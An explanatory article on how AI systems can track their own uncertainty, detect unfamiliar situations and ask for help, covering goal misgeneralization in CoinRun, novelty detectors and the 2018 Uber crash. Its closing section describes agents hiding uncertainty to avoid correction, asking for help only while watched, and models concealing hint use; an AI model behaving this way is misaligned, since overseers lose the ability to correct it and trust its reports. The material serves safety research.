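# Uncertainty Awareness and Cautious Behaviour in AI Systems Facing Unknown Situations

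## Uncertainty, novelty and caution: the basic ideas

Uncertainty awareness is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to track how reliable its judgement is in a given situation. AI safety researchers study it together with cautious behaviour, meaning what the system does when its judgement is unreliable. It might hold back, switch to a course of action that its designers know to be safe, or ask a person for help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as systems that "know what they don't know", so that a self-driving car, for instance, sounds an alarm in a scenario it cannot handle. Such a system would be useful where it performs well, without causing harm elsewhere.

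*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the problem with a robot that learned to make coffee on worktops holding only mugs and ingredients. In use, the robot encounters a worktop with a vase on it. Everything it saw in training is consistent with breaking the vase being bad, good or unimportant.

The robot is an agent, a system that chooses a sequence of actions in an environment. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Reward is a number that scores the results, such as one point for each good cup of coffee. During training, designers or their algorithms adjust the policy so that it earns more reward. Deployment is the robot's use after training. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in deployment, and a worktop unlike any in the training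 data is out-of-distribution. The robot misgeneralizes if it behaves well in training but wrongly in a new situation, for example by knocking a treasured vase to the floor as it reaches for the coffee tin. Adding vases to the training data would fix this problem, but no training set covers everything a kitchen may contain.

### Three capacities that can come apart

A robot that copes well with the vase registers that this worktop differs from earlier ones, represents how unsure it is about the result of reaching across, and picks an action that suits that uncertainty, such as stopping and calling the owner. Plaut divides the research into detecting shift or uncertainty and choosing an action. Uncertainty and novelty are different, but Plaut treats uncertainty as a convenient proxy for novelty where nobody can measure novelty directly.

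A situation can be new to a robot yet create hardly any uncertainty about what will happen. If the robot has to pour coffee into a mug in a shade of blue it has never seen, a detector that compares camera images with the training images may flag the mug, but the robot can still predict the result of pouring as accurately as before. Familiar situations can also be uncertain. If the owner has taken milk on half of all mornings for a year, with no pattern, the robot has seen the situation hundreds of times but still cannot predict the owner's choice with better than 50% accuracy.

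A system can also fail to act on signs of its own uncertainty. On 18 March 2018, an automated test car developed by Uber struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's official report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her about six seconds before the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that for the next five seconds, the software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It could not classify anything as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The changing labels were good evidence that the software did not know what was ahead, but the system was not designed to use that evidence to respond in time.

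A system can act carefully without detecting novelty or estimating its own uncertainty. For example, a robot whose motors can only move it slowly will be careful around everything, whether or not the object is fragile. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, looked at eight datasets and found that a neural network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best single guess the network could make without seeing the input. If designers arrange training so that this default guess leads to a safe action, the system will tend to be careful in unfamiliar situations, even though no part of it detects the unfamiliarity or computes a level of uncertainty.

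Because a system can have one of these capacities without another, experimenters have to test them separately. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, did so with three language models. In one set of experiments, the models answered two-way questions and then rated their confidence. In another, the experimenters warned the models in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong, and measured how far the models' choices shifted. They could not have inferred from a good score on the confidence ratings alone how the models would choose under risk.

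### Chance and ignorance

There are different kinds of uncertainty, and the kind determines which cautious actions are useful. Suppose a robot assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about its owner. These probabilities are called the prior before the robot takes some evidence into account, and the posterior afterwards. To forecast an event, the robot averages the event's probability under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's posterior probability.

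Suppose the system has two hypotheses about milk, and both put the chance of milk this morning at 50%, so its forecast is 50%. It also has two equally likely hypotheses about the vase. If the owner treasures the vase, breaking it is certain to bring a complaint, and if it is junk about to be thrown away, breaking it will bring none. The forecast of a complaint after a breakage is therefore also 50%. The system should still act differently in the two cases, because learning which vase hypothesis is true would tell it whether a breakage would bring a complaint, while learning which milk hypothesis is true would leave the forecast at 50%. The uncertainty about milk is called aleatoric because it comes from chance in the world, and the uncertainty about the vase is called epistemic because it comes from lack of knowledge.

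Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard way of putting numbers on this, before criticising it. It starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a forecast is. For an outcome Y with probabilities p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin has 1 bit. Write Θ for the unknown true hypothesis. The total then splits exactly:

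H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ).

The aleatoric part, H(Y | Θ), is the entropy that would remain, on average, if we knew the true hypothesis. The epistemic part, I(Y; Θ), is called mutual information and is the average amount by which knowing the true hypothesis would reduce the entropy. Every row below has the same 50% forecast and the same total entropy of 1 bit.

| Hypotheses, equally weighted | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
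|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Every value from 0% to 100% | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Wimmer and colleagues object to the value of 0.28 in the last row. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over all possible probabilities seems to know nothing, so a measure of ignorance should be highest there. Researchers also disagree about the row with 0% and 100%. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among hypotheses call that state maximal ignorance, while those who count the surviving hypotheses call it nearly minimal, since only two are left. Others define it by distance from the training data, so for them the answer depends on how much data lay nearby. Much of this disagreement is about what the number should measure. Mutual information measures how much knowing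 the true hypothesis would help with this particular forecast, which seems the right thing to know for a robot deciding whether to bother its owner about a vase.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in a working network than in theory. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two, from a wide range of methods, rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

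The vase example shows that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks usually describe it as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) presents a small mathematical model that closely matches the kitchen example. All training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit decides the label in a second region, which has no training examples. If the first region stands for clear worktops and the second for worktops with a vase, both vase hypotheses predict the clear mornings equally well, so a million such mornings leave the posterior equal to the prior. The epistemic uncertainty stays at one bit however many clear mornings are added, but a single observation from the second region removes it.

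Young concludes that no classification can keep both the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) and its usual definition (whatever more training data would remove). Young proposes dividing it into uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. More of the same data helps slowly when vases are rare. If one appears on one morning in a thousand, the robot needs on the order of a thousand mornings before its uncertainty changes much. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives a compatible rule, that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data or a richer set of hypotheses. Guidance from the owner would help the robot here, but more practice on clear worktops would not.

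### When every hypothesis is wrong

The example so far has assumed that one of the robot's hypotheses is true, which theorists call realizability. This assumption matters because an agent's uncertainty describes its own beliefs, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) stresses, and those beliefs are not generally guaranteed to match reality.

A robot can become almost certain of something false when the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about how often a nudged object topples, 20% and 70%, with equal prior weight, and the true rate is 50%. After 100 nudges and 50 topples, the posterior odds favour the 70% hypothesis by roughly 800,000 to 1, so almost no epistemic uncertainty remains. This is how Bayesian updating normally behaves. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves, under suitable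 conditions, that when the truth lies outside the model, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses nearest to it. "Nearest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Further data of the same kind generally does not help, according to the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026); it only makes the learner more confident in the nearest false hypothesis.

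*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) says the effect of using a wrong model can range from non-existent to profound, depending on what is wrong and what one wants to know. It recommends checking the model by means other than Bayesian updating within it. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) gives an example of a profound effect, in which a car at a fork in the road has a model that allows only a single bell-shaped spread of steering directions. Because half the example drivers went left and half went right, the model predicts the average and the car heads between the two lanes. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty computed with that same model does not reveal the danger.

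People often call such gaps unknown unknowns. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the engineering term "ontological" uncertainty for gaps in a specification that arise because nobody can list all the conditions of an open environment in advance. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, observes that whatever a model leaves out does not widen its error bars. For example, a robot with no concept of a vase may classify one as a tall mug with high confidence and start pouring a drink into it.

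This is a good reason to keep novelty detection separate from the representation of uncertainty. A detector that compares the camera image with past images can flag this worktop as unusual without a correct hypothesis about vases. It can therefore raise an alarm even when the posterior assigns high probability to a wrong hypothesis, provided the vase differs from a mug in the features the detector uses.

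### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. As Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, this measure groups answers by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers.

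Calibration is a poor measure of whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A robot that identifies objects correctly 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would be useless for deciding which objects to double-check. Servajean and Servajean give the opposite case, a participant who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones but are badly calibrated, because answers given at 99% are never right.

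Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. One measure of it, the area under the curve or AUC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. The AUC is 1 for the participant with the 99% errors and 0.5, no better than guessing, for the robot that always reports 80%. A system that is better at the task has more information to base its confidence on and tends to rank better for that reason alone, so Servajean and Servajean recommend comparing systems with a measure that corrects for task performance.

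Good ranking is enough for sending the most doubtful cases to a person, if someone has first worked out where to set the cut-off. Weighing a small benefit against the risk of a serious breakage also requires calibration, meaning probabilities that match how often things actually happen. Training can damage calibration while leaving much of the ranking ability intact. In Plaut's multiple-choice tests, language models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, but their probabilities still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Scores for both ranking and calibration also depend on the cases tested, so a score measured on clear worktops may not hold where there are vases.

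### What "aware" means

In the functional sense, a system is aware of its uncertainty if it has an internal state that tracks its own reliability and can guide what it does. Research on this capacity need not settle whether the system is conscious. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, likewise treat awareness as a measurable capacity to represent one's own states, abilities and surroundings, and distinguish it from subjective experience. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, define it by what a system can do with information in pursuit of a goal. They compare this with "situation awareness" in aviation, which covers perceiving what matters, interpreting it and anticipating changes. Nobody takes that term to imply that a flight crew has a shared mind.

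The functional definition requires an internal state that both tracks reliability and guides behaviour. A warning lamp that flashes at random does not qualify, even if it makes the robot stop, because its flashes are unrelated to reliability. A log file that records each doubtful classification does track reliability, but it guides no behaviour if no other part of the robot uses it. A system can also meet the definition to a greater or lesser degree. For example, its internal state may track reliability well among mugs and badly among vases.

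An earlier definition, in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018), has a different emphasis. It calls a system uncertainty-aware if the system judges its uncertainty by how similar the present situation is to the training data and how much relevant data there was, then tells a human decision maker how uncertain it is and why. The paper's formalism separates conflicting evidence from missing evidence. With two possible classes, a plain forecast would be 50% for each, whether the system had 50 relevant examples of each class or none. In the formalism, the system with 50 examples of each holds a belief of 0.49 in either class and an uncertainty of 0.02, while the system with none holds no belief in either and an uncertainty of 1.

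Kaplan and colleagues wrote about decision aids for the military, using an invented example as their main illustration. A commander is choosing a supply route through a city, and a neural network watching the marketplace cannot classify what the crowd is doing. The system's uncertainty about the route past the market is 0.13, while its belief that the route is safe is still 0.79. Once alerted to the source of the uncertainty, the commander's staff watch the footage and see a synchronised dance, which local experts recognise as a ritual before an attack. The software has no hypothesis about rituals, so it can only register that the images are unfamiliar, and people have to interpret them.

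That arrangement assumes a commander with a staff and some time. The 2018 definition covers only the steps up to the warning, after which the human chooses what to do. An agent alone in a kitchen has to do something until its owner replies, even if it only keeps still. The functional definition therefore requires that the internal state can guide the agent's own behaviour, and it no longer requires an explanation. It also doesn't specify how the system becomes uncertain, whereas Kaplan and colleagues tie uncertainty to the similarity and quantity of training data.

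## Unfamiliar situations: why training cannot cover them and how a system could notice one

In a research agenda of February 2026, Plaut argues that AI systems should detect unfamiliar situations and respond to them with care. The argument has five steps:

1. Many safety failures are cases of misgeneralization.
2. Any system that works in an open environment will eventually meet a distribution shift.
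3. Some shifts leave the right action undetermined by the training data.
4. People cannot supervise every action of every system.
5. Systems should therefore recognise when a situation is new or uncertain, ask for help, and act cautiously until the help arrives.

### How many failures are misgeneralization?

Plaut reasons that if a system does harm in deployment, the likely cause is a difference between deployment and training, since developers would presumably not release a system that did harm in training. The agenda includes some examples that clearly fit, such as the 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Plaut also includes jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get around a language model's refusals, because safety training has to generalize to inputs designed to defeat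 it.

The same reasoning extends to a system that behaves well only while people are watching. Researchers usually describe such a system as having the wrong goal. Plaut points out that nobody can observe a system's goal directly, and prefers to ask whether its good behaviour carries over from supervised situations to unsupervised ones, which makes the loss of supervision a distribution shift. That seems fair, but the proposed remedy suits this case poorly. A system that behaves worse when nobody is watching has already detected the shift, so a better novelty detector would not by itself make it safer.

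Plaut excludes several kinds of failure. Some problems already existed in training, where testers either missed them because they were rare or found them and judged them acceptable. Several agents can also cause harm together even if each behaves safely on its own, and most technical privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift. The agenda doesn't estimate how many failures remain after these exclusions, but its argument only requires that misgeneralization cause enough serious failures to be worth preventing.

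The line between misgeneralization and rare failures is blurred in practice. Suppose a vase appeared once in a million training mornings and the robot broke it. If the robot broke another vase after release, that would not count as misgeneralization, though stopping to call the owner would have prevented both breakages.

### The coin and the wall

The best-known demonstration that training can leave the goal undetermined uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies, walls and gaps to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. According to Plaut, agents trained this way collect the coin about 95%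 of the time by the end of training.

The experimenters then moved the coin to random places. The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because the agent can use all its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

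They define the distinction by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. One, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if an agent is pursuing some reward. The other, p_dev(τ), is its probability under a policy that is not pursuing anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed. For a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed, the probability was 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun the experimenters relied on watching what the agent did.

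They also examined the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each position and helps to train the policy. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times. The policy had apparently learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic had learned to value.

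The agent did miss the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a small advantage of this kind could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, rather than from trying to reach the coin.

It is easy to see why more training on the same levels would not help. Let R be a reward for reaching the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. The two coincide on every training level, so for every policy π,

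E_train[R | π] = E_train[R′ | π].

In some training environments, an algorithm that learns only from reward receives the same signals whichever goal the designers intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that it may result in goal misgeneralization. The algorithm may still learn the intended goal if its inductive biases, or built-in leanings, happen to favour it, but designers often cannot guess these biases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape generally mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

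Brown and Young's agents did not behave at random, however. They trained 108 agents in one or two stages on objects such as a red cross, then placed them in mazes with pairs of objects, many of which the agents had never encountered. For each agent, they fitted a single score to each object. These scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often, with 89.7% accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting. Designers may therefore be able to forecast part of what an agent will do in a new situation. A forecast would have warned the CoinRun designers about the wall, but only if they had thought to consider moved coins.

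New information during deployment does not necessarily correct the error either. Google DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a red expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that its reward was negative.

### Would broader training solve the problem?

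A little variety in training can greatly reduce goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues achieved this by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level coped with coins placed anywhere. When the coin and the wall are apart, the two goals earn different rewards, so the equation above no longer holds. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, it kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

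Designers do not have to know in advance which levels will separate the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on levels with the highest regret, meaning those where the agent's reward falls furthest short of what it could have been. An agent that always runs to the wall has high regret on a level with the coin elsewhere, so the training procedure tends to select such levels even if they are very rare. This requires that designers can train on those levels and that the reward is correct there. The paper acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases and that other methods may be necessary if no level that separates the goals is available before deployment.

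Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text, could provide this variety on a much larger scale. A model trained on many stories about kitchens, presents and broken heirlooms has good evidence that people dislike having their vases smashed, so it would not start with three equally plausible hypotheses about the vase on the worktop. On this view, much of what a small agent cannot determine from training in one game is already settled for a model with broad knowledge.

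A related argument is that a system capable of scientific research could also treat "get the coin" and "reach the wall" as rival hypotheses, then run an experiment or ask somebody, and that any system too limited to do this would be less dangerous anyway. But this largely supports Plaut's conclusion, because the capable system stays safe by noticing the ambiguity and resolving it before acting. It also has to recognise when an experiment is too risky, such as breaking the vase to see whether the owner complains.

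*CoinRun* describes an agent that learned to collect moved coins by continuing to train in the new levels without any reward information. An agent can learn from these levels that the coin and the wall are now in different places, but not which of them its designers wanted it to reach. Its success must therefore also depend on something else, such as a preference built into the method or a policy of visiting both. Visiting both is easy in CoinRun, but a robot may face possible goals that are incompatible, such as breaking a vase and leaving it intact.

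Evidence from language models gives some support to each side. Plaut's tests found that the probability a model assigns to its top answer is a better guide to whether that answer is right in more capable models, which should make some errors easier to catch. But Plaut also cites a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues in which language models of all sizes performed worse under distribution shift in a wide range of settings. Scale had therefore not removed the problem, though this result doesn't show how quickly the drop in performance is shrinking.

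After pretraining, frontier models also go through several further stages of training, which can be much narrower. Brown and Young cite 2025 work by Betley, MacDiarmid and others in which further training on new objectives led to unexpected and often concerning behaviour in frontier systems. In Brown and Young's mazes, preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences significantly. If the same holds for large models, both good and bad habits from pretraining may survive later training.

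Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models as of February 2026. One difficulty is that developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot easily tell which situations are new to a model. Six months later, *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) avoided this difficulty by creating the ambiguity in a later stage of training. Language models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A, so choosing A earned the same reward as working out the answer. The reward was correct on every question, but the models learned to go by position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data outside this training. Broad pretraining did not prevent this. Such an extreme pattern is easy to avoid once somebody has spotted it, so the experiment gives little evidence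 of how often subtler patterns have the same effect.

Broad training, then, probably makes undetermined situations much rarer but does not eliminate them, because some of the missing facts are local or recent. A robot cannot learn from any amount of general text that a particular vase is going to the dump on Friday, and new products, laws and customs keep appearing after training ends. Plaut's claim that distribution shift is inevitable is therefore hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often a shift will matter, which a designer needs to know when choosing between a better detector and more varied training.

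### One supervisor for each system

Plaut argues that people cannot guard against a system's mistakes by checking every action before it happens, because there will be too many systems and humans often react too slowly. Another AI system could do the checking, but it may misgeneralize too. Plaut instead proposes that the agent request supervision when it needs it. If each robot needs help for 1% of its working time, one person could in principle supervise dozens of them, as long as they do not all ask for help at once.

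The Tempe crash of 2018 shows that supervision can fail even when each system has its own supervisor. Uber's test car had an operator whose job was to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that she had been looking down towards her phone for an extended period and looked up about one second before impact. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and its weak oversight of operators.

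The way the software handled objects it could not identify made matters worse. Each time it changed its label for the pedestrian, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would continue across the road. It assumed that unknown objects, which it labelled "other", were stationary, and it did not consider them possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

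| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, classified her as "other", with a static path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternated between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
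| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

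Plaut lists the crash among real-world generalization failures, but it is not a clear example. The software could not recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk because its engineers had left that case out, and such crossings are common on city streets. The crash is better evidence for the last step of the argument. The software's "other" label was close to a novelty signal, but its designers made an optimistic assumption about objects with that label when they could have made the car slow down.

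Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as the system allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber claimed that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Hard braking in any emergency is a more general precaution than better recognition of jaywalkers, which makes just one more situation familiar. The braking does not depend on the software identifying what the car is about to hit.

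### Ways to detect novelty

One family of detectors measures how far a new input is from past data. The detector first turns each input into a list of numbers known as features, usually taken from a late layer of a neural network. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of training examples:

d(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Here f(x) is the input's feature list, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more in a feature that is usually stable. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and only 0.25 in the second. Deep SVDD, another distance-based method, trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small ball and scores a new input by its distance from the centre.

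An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, often from different random starting points. Training makes their answers similar on familiar inputs but constrains them less on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that an input is new. Disagreement can also serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, since each network represents a different hypothesis. The method fails if all the networks make the same mistake.

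The approach that requires the least computation uses a single network's own output. A classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and an agent gives one to each possible action. If the highest probability is below a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Variants use the entropy of the whole distribution or the raw scores from which the network calculates its probabilities.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these signals measures novelty itself. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had not needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, so the features it computed for the two overlapped heavily. Top probability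 has a related weakness, because it can be low for a blurred image of a familiar class and high for a dog that the network mistakes for a cat.

The researchers also tested whether the features of larger networks contained the information needed to tell familiar images from new ones. They trained a simple classifier on both kinds of image, which a real detector could not do, but it still could not fully separate them on difficult datasets. Where the features did contain useful differences, Mahalanobis distance often lost them among irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of novelty made detection worse for other kinds. Li and colleagues report that larger models, more data, ensembles and training on outliers do not remove the basic mismatch.

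Whether two situations are similar therefore depends on how the system represents them. Plaut gives the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. If they are alike in density and location, they probably carry a similar risk of cancer, and a system can safely apply what it has learned about one to the other. But suppose the risk jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm. If the system represents each spot only by its size in millimetres, the distance between them is 0.1. Adding a second number, which is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 10 for larger ones, increases the distance to √(0.1² + 10²), or just over 10. The larger spot is then unfamiliar to a system that has encountered only the smaller one.

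Whoever writes that second number must already know about the jump. Plaut replies that the agent does not need explicit access to a good representation, only some way to tell that a situation is unlike its past experience. The agenda leaves open whether standard detectors in effect compute distances in a suitable representation. The findings about cats and dogs suggest that they often do not, at least when the features come from a network that learned only to sort familiar classes.

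Even a good detector needs a threshold. Suppose it flags 90% of new situations and 5% of familiar ones, and one situation in a thousand is new. Out of 100,000 situations, it will flag 90 of the 100 new ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be genuine. Frequent false alarms are acceptable in a coffee robot that only pauses, but not in a car that brakes hard each time, which is the problem Uber's engineers were trying to solve.

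### Testing detectors in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such detectors would have prevented the CoinRun agent's failure. They trained one agent with the coin at the right-hand end and a second, expert agent with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent in levels with moved coins and let it ask the expert for a single action whenever a detector raised an alarm. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and varied the thresholds to compare methods that asked equally often.

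Five rules for when to ask for help, based on the agent's action probabilities, all improved on its performance without help and did not differ significantly from each other. But under these rules the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to the coin. Deep SVDD did better, particularly when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five rules and did about as well as SVDD.

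Trinh and colleagues trained two further decision-makers directly on the levels with moved coins to find out how much better a detector could be. Both did far better than any of the other methods. The one given the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the agent's internal features asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Training had not required the agent to track the coin, since running right was enough. A detector that depends on this internal state therefore cannot detect that the coin has moved.

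In a 2026 follow-up by Plaut, Czempin and other colleagues, the expert is called the mentor and takes over for the rest of the level after a single request. The random baseline now decides only once, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The rule of asking at every step with a fixed probability is called "Heuristic" in the follow-up.

| Rule for asking | Trinh and colleagues: help lasts one step | Plaut's account of the follow-up: help lasts to the end of the level |
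|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | Worse than a fixed chance at every step | One of the two best methods |
| Deep SVDD | About equal to a fixed chance at every step | No better than deciding at random at the start |
| Ensemble | Not in the study | No better than deciding at random at the start |
| Fixed chance at every step | Clearly better than low top probability | One of the two best methods |

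The longer handover explains why a fixed chance of asking for help at every step works as a rule about time. With a 1% chance per step, the agent has an 18% chance of having asked after 20 steps, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. If the agent runs into the coin quickly, the level usually ends before it asks. Otherwise, it will almost certainly ask eventually. Plaut compares this to a person who decides to get help after working on a task for a while without success.

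It probably also explains the improvement in the top-probability rule. An agent that becomes unsure at the wall gains little from one step of advice, because it turns back to the wall as soon as it regains control. If the mentor takes over permanently, one request is enough to get the coin, even if it comes late.

According to Plaut, SVDD and the ensemble failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually design detectors to find. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour across several random starting points for training, which suggests another reason the ensemble failed. Networks that have all learned to run right will tend to agree when the coin is elsewhere, leaving little disagreement for an ensemble to detect.

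These results do not show that simple rules are safe. The time-based rule works because reaching the wall without the coin carries no penalty and leaves time to go back. If the wall were deadly, asking there would be useless. Plaut suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies on reaching the wrong goal, which would be a fairer test of early detection. The differences in performance are also modest, with average returns on Plaut's chart between roughly 8 and 10 points out of 10. This implies that even an agent that never asks gets the coin in most levels, presumably because the coin is often on its way.

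Elaborate detectors also do poorly outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments. Simple rules based on the agent's output significantly beat Deep SVDD in ten, and asking the expert for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, outperformed more sophisticated methods in several. The experts in these tests were computer programs, and a person who had to answer random requests all day might be less reliable.

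### Systems that hide their doubts

The CoinRun agents had nothing to gain from hiding their uncertainty. A more capable system with a goal its designers did not intend might benefit from hiding its uncertainty, because asking for help gives people a chance to correct the system. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, but replies that the approach is meant for use in training, not for catching such agents after release. An agent that training has left unsure of its true objective has an incentive to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the answer.

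This reply assumes that training works as intended, but a habit of asking for help can also misgeneralize. Suppose a supervisor's camera is always on during training. An agent that learns to ask for help only when it is in doubt and the camera is on will earn the same reward as one that learns to ask whenever it is in doubt. The two agents will behave differently only when the camera is off, just as the two goals in CoinRun led to different behaviour only when the coin was moved.

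A system can also fail to report something it has detected without any plan to deceive. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* describes tests in which reasoning models answered questions accompanied by misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning but not in its answer, so a supervisor who read only the answers would have missed the acknowledgement.

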